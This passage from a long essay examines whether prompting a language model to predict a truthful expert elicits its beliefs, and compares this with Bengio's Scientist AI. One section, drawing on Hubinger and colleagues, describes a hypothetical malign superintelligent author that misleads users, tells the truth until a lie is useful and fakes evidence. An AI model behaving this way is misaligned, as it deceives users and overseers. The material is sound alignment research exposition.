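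Burns also proposed a less demanding version, in which the prompt makes the model give modest weight to a truthful superhuman speaker without making that speaker the most likely author. To predict what the speaker might say, the model would have to work out whether claims are true, and researchers could then look for the result in its activations. Burns thought it much easier to get a model to compute whether a claim is true than to get it to output the answer. This supports the proposal's idea that conditioning on a truthful author brings out what a model has learned, but Burns did not go on to treat the predicted answer as the model's belief. He thought the outputs of a model like GPT-3 were still essentially predictions of what people would say.

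Christiano replied to Burns that he agreed with the prediction about correct answers and, on a suitable reading, with the claim that the model would represent truth. He thought the key question was how simple it would be to decode that representation. A truthful reporter has to compete with one that uses all the model's knowledge to give whichever answer minimizes the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions in training. If truth has a very simple representation in the network, telling the truth is simpler than almost any way of merely seeming truthful, and researchers should be able to extract the model's beliefs fairly easily. Christiano saw less reason to expect a simple representation when a model understands things that humans don't, because ordinary sentences about the world might then correspond to something complicated inside the model.

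Burns and Christiano gave fairly similar odds. Burns thought there was about a 75% to 80% chance that superhuman models would represent truth in the relevant way. Most of that probability came from cases where someone first modifies the model, for instance with a suitable prompt. Christiano thought there was a better than even chance that telling the truth would be simpler than minimizing the loss, at least until models were some way past human level.

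Simplicity also matters for prompting, even though prompting doesn't train a reporter. A series of correct answers fits an author who says what is true and one who says what the best-informed people would accept equally well. The two differ only on questions outside the prompt, where the model's prediction depends on which way of continuing the pattern is simpler for the network.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

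Hubinger and colleagues raise a different problem for superhuman authors. A user can condition a model only on observations, not directly on facts. In the guarded diamond example, the user can condition on "the camera shows a diamond" but not on "there is a diamond". Similarly, a user can write in a prompt that the author is infallible without making that true, so the model still has to infer what most probably produced the text.

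They illustrate this with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, it wrote text presented as a full solution. They point out that this shows only that the model predicted a document of that kind, which may not be the model's best attempt at a solution.

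If the text on the page is better than a human could write, the most probable author may be an AI. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely the work of exceptional human players, while by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. For any evidence *e* about an author,

$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid e)}{P(\text{human} \mid e)} = \frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{human})} \times \frac{P(e \mid \text{AI})}{P(e \mid \text{human})}$$

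The first ratio on the right rises as AI systems write more of the world's text. The second rises as the prompt requires more of its author, because fewer humans could meet the requirements.

An AI author may not be truthful. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a malign superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people and hostile to them, that publishes work designed to mislead whoever asks for it. Such a system could produce almost any text a user might ask for, so if it existed, the probability of seeing the text in the prompt would be close to 1. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to such a system existing, and a probability of 1 in a million to humans producing the text. The odds are then about 100 to 1 that the malign system wrote it. This can happen even if the training text contains no examples of malign AI and the predicting model is not superhuman. Hubinger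 and colleagues compare the model to a person doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence, whose advice nobody should trust.

By the same calculation, the 30 correct answers in Burns's hypothetical prompt do not distinguish a truthful superhuman author from one who tells the truth until a lie would be useful. The answers make a human author very improbable, but both kinds of superhuman author would get all 30 right. If the model initially assigns the two kinds equal probability, it will still do so after the thirtieth answer, and their answers may differ on the next question.

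Hubinger and colleagues consider many remedies and admit that all of them have limits. One is to describe a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, for example with news that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. This lowers the chance that someone builds a dangerous AI later, but not the chance that one already exists, and an existing AI could have faked the news. Developers could train the model only on text from a time when such an AI was less plausible, but the model would then miss everything written since. They could instead remove AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict an AI author. They would have to catch nearly all of it, and even then an AI could manipulate what people write.

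Conditioning on a world where developers build AI by a trustworthy method requires some idea of what that method is, and anyone who had that idea could use the method directly. Users could also split a hard problem into parts that humans might plausibly solve, and run the model on each part separately. But if each run has an independent chance *p* of predicting a deceptive AI, they should expect such a prediction after about 1/*p* runs. They also can't safely feed the results of one run into the next, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is even less likely to have come from humans.

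The remaining remedy is to ask only for what humans could work out. Hubinger and colleagues think that careful conditioning could safely elicit work as good as any conceivable human or group of humans could produce, but that asking for anything better would almost certainly lead the model to predict an AI author. This limit still leaves many questions the proposal could use. A group of researchers with enough time could have found the connection between the two medicines, so a prediction of their conclusion would reveal it. The method fails when a model has learned something that no group of humans could find out, which is the kind of case Christiano and colleagues designed the diamond example to represent.

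Hubinger returned to some of these arguments in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He wrote that training purely on prediction had so far produced predictors rather than agents with their own goals, even as models grew much larger, though he allowed that this might change. Some readers disagreed, and one replied that the two categories overlap because a good enough predictor would develop goals beyond the prediction it was making. Another thought that agency is just hard to learn and that signs of it were starting to appear. If these critics are right, a model's answer might serve the model's own goals instead of being, as the proposal assumes, its best prediction of what an author would write.

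If Hubinger is right, the answer is still a prediction, and the model might still predict what an untrustworthy AI would say. The danger depends on what kinds of AI the model treats as likely to exist. Hubinger considers most current language models fairly well aligned. If most of the AI answers in a model's training data were honest, the model might reasonably predict that an AI author would be honest too. But he also expects alignment to become much harder as models improve. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted in a 2023 paper that, without a remedy, predicting the work of future AI systems is safe only if those systems were going to be safe anyway.

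## The case for training on truth rather than prompting for a truthful author

When a model answers a question about the world by predicting what a writer would say, the answer can be wrong because the writer is mistaken, as an expert might be, or lying, as a superhuman AI might be. The second objection to the proposal is that a model shouldn't answer by predicting any writer, even an idealized one. On this view, the model's internal states must aim at truth, and only training can give them that aim. The argument has a philosophical version, about what makes a state a belief, and an engineering version, which is a design for a system called Scientist AI.

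### What makes a belief defective

Hofweber and colleagues start from the difference between believing and imagining. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if she isn't one. If she believes she is one, her belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so to find out whether a network has beliefs, we should ask what would make its internal states defective.

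A base model's internal states are defective only if they don't help it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that these states represent the world, and that a base model may contain a whole, perhaps mostly accurate, model of the world. But an inaccurate model of the world might be simpler and help the network learn the text more efficiently, in which case it wouldn't be defective. Since falsehood alone never makes these states defective, they aren't beliefs.

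If this is right, a prompt can't turn them into beliefs, because it doesn't change the task that shaped them. When a page describes its author as a truthful physicist, a base model's task is still to predict what would come next on such a page, whether or not that is true.

Hofweber and colleagues think that further training might succeed where a prompt can't. If people rate a model's answers for truthfulness and developers train it to get higher ratings, its states acquire the function of producing true answers. Connecting the model to a camera might have a similar effect, and so might training it from the start on text selected for being true. Someone must have selected the text because it was true, not for some other reason, since the argument concerns what the states are supposed to do.

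Suppose two developers train identical networks on the same accurate encyclopedia, one because she has checked every sentence and the other because it was free. The two networks give the same answers to every question, but on this account, oddly, only the first is a good candidate for having beliefs. A user deciding how far to trust the answers has no reason to prefer the first network. So the argument counts against calling a predicted expert's answer the model's own credence, but not against using that answer.

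Hofweber and colleagues also raise a doubt about their first remedy. A person who rates answers can reward only what she believes to be true, so her ratings may not track the truth closely enough. They leave this open, and note that similar puzzles arise about human perception, which may show us only how things appear. For language models, the doubt matters in practice. In the example of the two medicines that damage the liver together, doctors who rated the answers would mark down a model that called the combination dangerous. Such training would favor the human simulator, as Christiano and colleagues feared.

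### Separating facts from what people wrote

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a system that would learn about disputed claims without anyone rating its answers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build this system. The system's central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. For "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05. Bengio said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that making a system honest requires changing only the training objective and how the data is processed.

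Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require every training record to be either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that somebody said something, along with the source, place and date. For example, "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", which is true if he said it. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, called this conversion "truthification" because it turns doubtful sentences into true ones. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, give the example of Ptolemy, who was wrong that the Sun revolves around the Earth, though it is true that he wrote it.

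Relabeling the data would not be enough, because a network that learned only who says what would still be predicting writers. The design therefore adds latent variables, which are quantities that the records don't contain but that help explain them. Whenever a record has someone claiming X, "X is true" must be among the possible explanations that the system considers. A component called the Explainer proposes explanations, which may also include the writer's motives, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. Training adjusts these probabilities towards the Bayesian posterior,

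$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here *y* is the statement in question, *x* is any context the user supplies, *D*ₙ is the set of *n* training records, and *P*₀ gives the probabilities before any records are taken into account. Bengio and colleagues suggest a *P*₀ that favors theories with short descriptions.

The user can then ask about a claim in two ways. With the communication syntax, the user asks whether someone would say X, and Bengio expects the answer to match a base model's prediction. With the factual syntax, the user asks whether X is true. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with pages that say the Earth is flat. Ordinary training on those pages would produce a model that repeats the claim, while Scientist AI should instead learn more about the people who write such pages.

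LawZero rejects the idea of building a replica of an excellent scientist, mainly on safety grounds. Real scientists have biases and allegiances, so a perfect replica would have them too, along with goals that nobody could control. The replica might also flatter its users, and LawZero mentions Oppenheimer's reputation as a skilled manipulator. LawZero prefers to think of the Predictor as a network of theories that people can query. A defender of the idealized author could reply that this author has no such faults by definition, but a model would still have to predict the author's statements from the writing of people who have those faults.

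### The two medicines again

Suppose we ask both systems whether the two medicines are safe together. A base model that predicts a well-informed doctor's answer gives "yes" a probability near 1, as before.

Scientist AI would treat the harm as a latent variable and ask how well it explains the records. With invented figures, the probabilities might be:

| Record | If the combination is harmful | If it is safe |
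|---|---|---|
| A doctor asked about the combination writes that it is safe | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A patient's reported liver test is abnormal | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A patient's reported liver test is normal | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Suppose the odds that the combination is harmful start at 1 to 1,000. The doctors' statements don't change these odds, however many there are, because doctors would write the same thing whether or not it is harmful. Each abnormal test multiplies the odds by 4, and each normal one by 2/3. If 20 patients report independent results and half are abnormal, the odds rise by a factor of about 18,000, to 18 to 1. "The combination is safe," in factual syntax, then gets a probability of about 0.05, while "A doctor will say that the combination is safe," in communication syntax, still gets 0.99.

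The patients' test results are evidence about the variable in the factual query, but asking a base model for a doctor's answer leaves them mostly unused.

### What the paper proves and assumes

Bengio and colleagues prove that if the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions users ask, the share of those questions on which it is overconfident goes to zero as training continues. For a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor is overconfident when it gives a claim a probability above 0.95 although the posterior gives it less than 0.9, or below 0.05 although the posterior gives it more than 0.1. Every such failure is a gap of more than 0.05 between the Predictor and the posterior, so convergence eventually removes nearly all of them.

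The posterior itself can be wrong if the records are misleading or too few. Training penalizes the Predictor for departing from what the evidence supports, even when the evidence supports a false claim. It may be unfair to ask for more, since people can't do better than their evidence either. By Hofweber and colleagues' standard, the Predictor is still a better candidate for having beliefs than a base model, because its developers intend its probabilities to be about whether statements are true.

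The paper's main theorem is about safety. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it would raise the odds of some specified harm above a set limit, even with a guardrail that withholds risky answers. The theorem states that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \leq C \times R$$

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar training loss, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice, and that the theorem is simple algebra if we accept that *C* exists.

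They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a chatbot could do such harm only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error independently had a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the example only illustrates the scale. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, so it doesn't guarantee that the Predictor would be right about the two medicines.

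The paper reports no experiments, and it gives requirements for sorting records but no algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, with experiments still to come. The tests Bengio and colleagues suggest include asking about the same claim in both syntaxes and checking that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. They don't plan to start from an existing language model, though they think experiments with one could provide evidence. Prompting for an expert, by contrast, can be used with existing models.

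### Who sorts the records

The developers decide what counts as a fact, and labeling a false statement as a fact does more harm than labeling a true one as a communication act. Every factual observation is certain under the posterior, so no later evidence can lower the probability of a false statement labeled as a fact. If a true statement is labeled as a communication act, its truth is still open and other records can support it.

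Bengio and colleagues therefore treat a record as a communication act by default, and in his talk Bengio included even the claims in scientific papers. But their examples don't always follow this rule. The paper lists "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Both are conclusions drawn from a great deal of evidence, not direct measurements or proven theorems. Whoever admits them as facts is deciding which scientific conclusions are settled, which is the kind of judgment the proposal was meant to get from a reliable author. The developers could avoid making that judgment by leaving such conclusions as latent variables and admitting only the measurements behind them.

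Bengio and colleagues argue that moral claims can be sorted without deciding whether such claims can be true at all, because philosophers who disagree about that can still agree that someone *said* "torture is wrong". They claim accuracy only for statements that are definitely true or false, and they don't promise that the Predictor would arrive at moral truth.

### From measurements to disputed claims

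A strict rule leaves few examples of factual syntax, mostly from science, mathematics and code. Users will want to ask about history, politics and medicine, where nearly every record is a communication act. Bengio and colleagues reply that the latent variables give the Predictor practice in every subject, since it must assign a probability to the truth of each claim that somebody makes. They also expect facts to be the best explanations of what people write. If a compound has some property, that one fact can explain many people's statements about it, which would otherwise need separate explanations.

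But this training rewards only explanations that fit the records, and never compares a latent variable with the truth. In the medicines example, the variable named "The combination is safe" might come to represent medical opinion, which explains the doctors' statements well, while a different variable might explain the blood tests. The factual query would then return a probability near 1, which is the doctor's answer again.

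Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely because the same words appear in so many other records. The model would need one meaning of "safe" for medicines with well-measured effects and another for this pair, which would make it more complicated than a model with a single meaning. The argument is fairly convincing for liver damage, which doctors measure all the time, but weaker for claims further from anything measurable. The paper treats it as a premise to test.

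When an audience member asked which part of the program might prove hardest, Bengio named the meaning of the latent variables. He said he couldn't completely rule out that it would drift, and suggested checking the variables against an ordinary language model's understanding. That check would catch a variable whose meaning had become bizarre, but it might miss one that had come to mean "doctors consider this safe", since the ordinary model may also treat the combination as safe.

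Bengio's fallback is that the system need not report all the information it has. In the worst case, he says, it would confirm only what humans could work out and answer "unknown" to the rest, but its confident answers would be trustworthy. This holds only in the limit of enough data and computation, and it applies directly only to claims that follow from the data. For uncertain claims, he would ask whether the posterior probability lies in some range, such as 0.90 to 0.95, because that question has a definite answer. A guardrail can handle "unknown" by blocking the action, but someone trying to read the system's credences can't tell from "unknown" whether it has no information or has information it doesn't report.

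### Whether factual syntax is another author

A skeptic could say that training on truth still has the model predict a reliable author, with the developers' sorting process in that role. The Predictor learns that the statements it sees in factual syntax are the ones the sorting process approved, so "X is true" might come to mean "the sorting process would approve X". This would be a natural description of a base model trained on text with source labels, since the label would be one more piece of context that makes a careful source more likely.

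The latent variables are supposed to make training on truth different from prompting for a truthful author. When two people contradict each other, their claims can't both be true, even though the records of what they said are. The Predictor has to find one consistent set of facts that explains what everybody said, including the people who were wrong. No single author's habits would explain all those statements. But this argument again depends on whether the variables keep their ordinary meanings.

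Even if they don't, an author who approves only measurements and proofs would be more useful than a typical expert. Predicting whether she would approve "The combination damages the liver" means predicting what the tests would show. She would still fail where measurements mislead. In the guarded diamond example, a careless process might record as fact, based on the camera footage, that the diamond is in the vault, while a careful one would record only that the camera showed a diamond and leave the diamond's location as a latent variable.

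The Predictor would then need to express the tampering in words. Bengio and colleagues claim only to have partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a network might contain information that it can't express in any statement. If its information about the theft were all of this kind, a question in factual syntax would not elicit it.

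## Whether "reliable" can be specified without circularity

LawZero's developers have to decide which statements count as facts. A user who prompts a model to predict what a reliable author would say has to describe that author instead, and the obvious description is someone who says what is true. This looks circular, because she wants the author's answer to find out what the model takes to be true, but she has already used truth to pick the author.

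Suppose a museum wants to know how probable a model finds it that a newly discovered painting is by Vermeer. The museum could describe the author in at least five ways. (The figures about paintings in this section are invented.)

| Specification | Author in the prompt | What a perfect predictor returns |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Someone who says "yes" exactly when the painting is a Vermeer | The probability that it is a Vermeer |
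| Credentials | A curator of Dutch paintings | What such curators tend to say |
| Track record | Someone whose last ten attributions were correct | What people with such records tend to say |
| Method | A calibrated expert who has read the laboratory report | The probability such an expert would give on that evidence |
| Agreement | Many different authors, one per prompt | Whatever answer most of them share |

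### An author who is right by definition

Let p be the claim that the painting is a Vermeer, and let $a^*$ be an author who says "yes" if p is true and "no" if it is false. Then

$$P(\text{yes} \mid a^*) = 1 \times P(p \mid a^*) + 0 \times P(\text{not-}p \mid a^*) = P(p \mid a^*)$$

If the presence of such an author is not evidence about who painted the picture, P(p | $a^*$) equals P(p). A model that gives a 0.7 probability to the picture being a Vermeer should therefore predict "yes" with probability 0.7. This author is never unsure, so all the uncertainty in the prediction is the model's. An expert who was 70% confident, by contrast, would say "yes" every time.

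The first specification returns the number the museum wants. But the model can produce that number only if it already has a value for P(p), and training on text guarantees only that the model has probabilities for strings of words.

The description of an infallible author also fits nobody who wrote the training text. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) assumes that no single source is truthful about everything, and defines truthful text as text consistent with the facts that most experts in a field agree on. A model that used this definition would still give the museum the curators' opinion. Calling the author infallible might even make the model less likely to predict what a reliable author would say, because people who write that somebody is never wrong are often trying to sell something.

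### Defining a credence and eliciting one

How much the circularity matters depends on how the museum uses the description. The museum might use it to define the model's credence in p as the probability of a "yes" from an author who says "yes" exactly when p is true. By the equation above, this defines the model's credence in p as the probability the model gives to p, which provides no new reason to think that base models have credences.

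Alternatively, the museum might assume that the network already contains an estimate of p, perhaps because such estimates help it predict auction reports. The museum would then look for words that make the output depend on that estimate. This is *eliciting* a credence, and it needn't be circular. A lawyer can ask a witness to tell the truth without defining truth or knowing what happened. The request works if the witness remembers and is willing to answer honestly. Similarly, the word "true" in a prompt may make the network's output depend on its estimate, even if the word doesn't help explain what the network's credence is.

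To say it is eliciting a credence, the museum needs evidence from outside the procedure that the model has an estimate. If the predicted answer is the only evidence, the museum is again defining the credence rather than eliciting it. Smolin and Wilder found that a single number per case predicts many of a strong model's answers and bets. This is the right kind of evidence, though a model that simulated one coherent person would show the same pattern.

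### An author who is right this time

Instead of requiring infallibility, the museum might write only that the author's verdict on this painting later proved correct. This condition changes the answer, even though it seems to assume nothing about who made the painting.

Suppose the author is a generous authenticator. She says "yes" to 90% of real Vermeers, but says "no" to only 50% of the others. The model's probability for p is 0.7. She can be right in two ways, by saying "yes" to a Vermeer (0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63) or "no" to another painting (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). So

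$$P(p \mid \text{she is right}) = \frac{0.63}{0.63 + 0.15} = \frac{0.63}{0.78} \approx 0.81$$

Since the expert is right, she says "yes" exactly when the painting is a Vermeer, so the predicted probability of "yes" is also 0.81. The model has learned nothing about the painting itself, but her being right is evidence that it is a Vermeer, because she is right more often about Vermeers than about other paintings.

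In general, if *a* is her accuracy when p is true and *b* her accuracy when it is false, conditioning on her being right multiplies the odds of p by *a*/*b*. Here that is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If *a* and *b* are equal, the odds don't change and the probability stays at 0.7, however accurate she is. A dealer who calls every painting a Vermeer can be right only if this one is, so conditioning on his being right gives a probability of 1. A skeptic who never accepts a painting gives 0. The museum could therefore get almost any answer by choosing a different author.

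Even a perfectly impartial author may not help, because the model learned from what people wrote down, and they write about a correct verdict that a painting is a Vermeer more often than a correct verdict that it is a copy. If they report half of the first kind and 1% of the second, a prompt that resembles such a report multiplies the odds that the painting is a Vermeer by 50, which raises the probability from 0.7 to above 0.99.

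Researchers have studied the same effect in systems that choose actions by predicting what a successful agent would do. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a simple gambling problem in which one action always pays 1 and two others pay random amounts. Methods that condition on a high payoff fail at it even with unlimited data, because some of the agents who did well were only lucky. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, trace the error to treating a chosen goal as an observation. Conditioning on the goal then gives false information about hidden facts. The museum wrote that the verdict proved correct, though nobody has checked it, and the model adjusts its predictions as if the verdict had been confirmed.

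The problem can take another form when an author reasons in several steps. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players choose a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. The best plan is to choose diamonds every time. But if players choose at random, a quarter of them start with a heart and win, and only an eighth win with three diamonds. A model that predicts a winner's first move will therefore choose a heart two times in three. Similarly, if most writers make a mistake somewhere in a long argument, telling the model in the prompt that the author reaches a correct conclusion may make it predict a shortcut.

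### Credentials

The museum can ask for a curator's answer without circularity because a job title doesn't refer to p. But the answer will reflect curators' opinions, including their shared mistakes, and will depend on the judgment of whoever chose the curators.

One could define an expert by what credentials are meant to indicate. *What Do Experts Know* discusses Alvin Goldman's proposal that experts are people who hold many true beliefs about their subject. To exclude undergraduates who have taken one chemistry course, the definition might require someone to be in the 99.99th percentile for holding true beliefs and avoiding false ones. Being wrong about one painting would hardly change a person's percentile, so this definition can pick out an expert without first settling whether p is true. But scoring everyone's beliefs would require a long list of truths about Dutch painting. Degrees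 and appointments are an easier-to-check substitute for that list, but how well they identify experts depends on the people who award them.

Claims of credentials are also just text. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a prompt titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could introduce either a serious book or an April Fools' joke. They suggest adding details that would be unlikely to accompany a joke, such as detailed reviews on other sites and cryptographically signed testimonials from researchers.

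Labeling all training text with its web address could make credentials more dependable. Someone could still fake a label, but Hubinger and colleagues think that if false labels never appear in training, the model would learn to treat labels as genuine, so a user could safely put a false one in a prompt. The museum could then label its question as a page from a leading journal of art history and get the model's prediction of what the journal would print. This would screen out jokers and impostors, but the prediction would still include the journal's mistakes.

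### Track records

Earlier correct answers give information about the author without changing p. Suppose the model considers two kinds of author equally likely, a careful one who is right about 90% of paintings and a careless one who is right about 60%. A prompt shows ten earlier paintings, all answered correctly. Each answer multiplies the odds in favor of the careful author by 0.9/0.6, so after ten they are about 58 to 1. If the earlier paintings are unrelated to the new one, the probability that the new one is a Vermeer is still 0.7.

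The predicted probability of "yes" will be slightly off because even the careful author makes mistakes. If she is right 90% of the time, whether the true answer is "yes" or "no", she says "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Someone who knew her accuracy could correct for this and recover 0.7. The earlier figure of 0.81, by contrast, came from an assumption about this particular painting.

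The museum must choose the earlier questions carefully. If all ten paintings were Vermeers, the dealer who calls everything a Vermeer would have a perfect record, which the careful author would match only about 35% of the time. The prompt would then favor the dealer by nearly 3 to 1. Using five Vermeers and five copies would rule him out. Joshi and colleagues mention a similar weakness in TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The correct answer is often "no", so a model could score well by being contrary.

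A harder problem is that, for most old paintings, other experts judge whether the earlier answers were correct. Their mistakes favor an author who repeats the consensus, just as mislabeled scenes favored the human simulator. If the judges are right 95% of the time, an author who repeats the consensus is about 170 times as likely to have 100 answers all marked correct as one who always tells the truth. The museum could instead look for someone the judges had marked wrong on exactly the paintings where they were mistaken, but it would have to know which paintings those were.

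Where outcomes can be observed, they can be used to test an expert's reliability without relying on anyone's opinion. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, show that contracts based on predictions can separate experts from non-experts if expertise is an ability to acquire information and refine one's beliefs. This definition of expertise suits the idealized author, who has to respond to evidence and not just hold the right opinions. But a contract that rewards good predictions needs an outcome to score them against, which is available every day for weather forecasts but may never be available for a dispute about who painted a picture in the 1660s.

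An author's record on paintings with surviving receipts is still some evidence about her judgment of the rest. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the same skills apply to both groups. Paintings with receipts might also be easier to attribute, since the artist's name was on file.

### Method and the evidence gap

The museum could describe how the author forms opinions without saying whether the painting is a Vermeer. It could write in the prompt that she is calibrated and has read a laboratory report, and paste in the report.

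Calibration alone is not enough, since a calibrated author could ignore the report and always give the share of such discoveries that are Vermeers. So we also have to specify what evidence she uses, which creates a problem if she has any evidence that the model lacks.

An author who has seen how a coin landed will say "heads" or "tails" with complete confidence. A model that hasn't seen the coin gives each answer a probability of 0.5. If the author is instead asked for her probability of heads, she will say 1 or 0, and the model still can't tell which. The average of the probabilities that the authors it considers possible would state is 0.5, which is the right credence for the model to have. But none of those authors would say 0.5, and no single answer sampled from the model would be 0.5 either.

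The post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* explains why the problem is easy to miss. Drawing an answer from the average is mathematically the same as guessing what the expert saw and then answering as confidently as if the guess were an observation, and the answer doesn't show that this happened. The problem also arises when the expert has seen nothing extra but is better at mental arithmetic than the model, which will copy her confidence without being able to do the sum.

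The error gets worse if the drawn answer goes back into the context. In an example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes contains a prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from her choices without seeing what she knew. At first the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. But once it has picked box 1 at random, it gives that box a probability of 1, because the expert only ever opened box 1 when the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. They correct it by treating the model's own choices as interventions, which are not evidence of what was already in the boxes, so the probability stays at 1/2. Douglas and colleagues describe a language model that guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper, then treats its own sentence as evidence that he did.

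A predicted expert might write, "The X-ray shows a signature under the varnish," when nobody has supplied an X-ray, and everything she writes afterwards will assume the signature exists. The museum should either read the probability of "yes" before the model has written anything, or average over many runs that each start afresh. If the model writes out its reasoning, each run has to include new reasoning, because that is where the model would imagine the evidence.

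Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions eliminates such delusions, so post-trained models may be less prone to them. But if Kang and colleagues are right, conditioning on an author also affects those models least.

An average of 0.5 also conceals whether nobody knows the answer or the experts know and the model doesn't. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, found a way to tell these cases apart. They train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question, and let it see the first while predicting the second. If a calibrated model's prediction improves, there was something about the process that it didn't know. For an answer *y*, the variance of the true probability around the model's estimate is

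$$V(y) = P(y)\,\big(P(y \text{ again} \mid y) - P(y)\big)$$

With a fair coin, the model learns nothing about the next toss from the first, so V is 0. If the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, the chance of a second head after a first is 0.82. V is then 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. Its square root is 0.4, the distance from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1.

A large V for curators would show that they share information or convictions that the model can't predict, but not that they are right. Measuring V requires answers from curators who haven't read each other's work. It also requires a specially trained model, so the museum couldn't do this by prompting.

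Finally, the method specification relies on stated probabilities, which may not track correctness well in current models. Kumaran (2026) found in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence in an answer is a much better predictor of whether the model will later stand by the answer or abstain than of whether the answer is correct. This held across various prompts in four models without step-by-step reasoning, and also in four reasoning models. In Gemma 4, shifting the internal activity specific to stated confidence changed how the model later abstained. These models were rating their own answers, and a predicted expert's numbers might behave differently. Still, the museum shouldn't assume that writing "calibrated" in a prompt produces calibrated numbers.

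### Agreement across many prompts

If no author is clearly the right one, the museum could ask for many authors' answers and see where they agree. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) treats an answer that stays the same over repeated sampling as a sign of strong belief. This procedure doesn't refer to truth, and it can work well when the authors' errors are independent. If 25 such authors are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time.

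However, a single network predicts what all 25 authors would say, from one body of text. If an old catalogue attributed the painting to the wrong artist and everyone copied it, the authors will all give the same wrong answer. Giving equal weight to curators, poets and plumbers would also bring back the mixture that the proposal was meant to replace.

Published comparisons don't settle how good a measure agreement is. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that one earlier study found agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence, while another found stated scores better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Even for the same answers, which signal looks better can depend on how researchers measure it. Agreement seems more useful as a check on the other specifications. For example, if the answer changes when the curator moves from Boston to Chicago,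 something other than the painting is affecting it.

### The same regress in ethics

Moral philosophers have long faced a version of this problem. According to ideal observer theories, an act is right if an observer in ideal conditions would approve of it. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, notes that one cannot define these conditions as the ones in which observers get the right results, "on pain of circularity".

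Roderick Firth's 1952 theory makes the observer omniscient, but only about non-ethical facts. This avoids circularity because the observer knows one kind of thing and judges another. The museum can't do quite the same, since who painted the picture is an ordinary fact that an omniscient author would know. It could give the author every relevant fact except that one, such as the age of the canvas and the names of its owners. But critics of Firth object that people can't know how so idealized an observer would react, and a model that has read nothing by such an author is in a similar position.

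Ben-Moshe prefers a more modest observer, which he takes from Adam Smith. People start with the actual spectators around them and correct for faults they have learned to recognize, such as misinformation or a personal stake. The museum could do the same by asking for a curator who has read the laboratory report and earns nothing from a sale. It can recognize these faults without knowing who painted the picture. Someone may ask why these are the right corrections, and the same question can be asked about any answer. Ben-Moshe accepts that his theory starts from a commitment to impartiality. The museum would also need a starting commitment, perhaps to trust pigment tests over family legends.

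Choosing between human experts leads to a similar regress. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how laypeople should decide which of several rival experts to believe. A layperson who could judge the experts' arguments would hardly need the experts, and if she consults another expert about which one to trust, she has to choose that expert too. She can stop the regress when the experts predict something she can check for herself.

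The regress is worse if the ideal responses *make* something right than if they are only *evidence* of what is right. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* observes that philosophers who think moral facts consist in our responses rarely count all our actual responses. They privilege some, and they need a reason for the choice. A shopkeeper has a good reason to adjust a faulty scale because the flour has a weight whatever the scale shows. If the reading itself determined the weight, there would be no independent weight for the scale to match.

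The same choice arises for the proposal. If the model's credence is just the predicted answer of some author, it is hard to say why that author should be a curator rather than a plumber. If the model has its own estimate, the museum has a reason to prefer the author whose answers depend most on that estimate.

### What a non-circular specification would have to achieve

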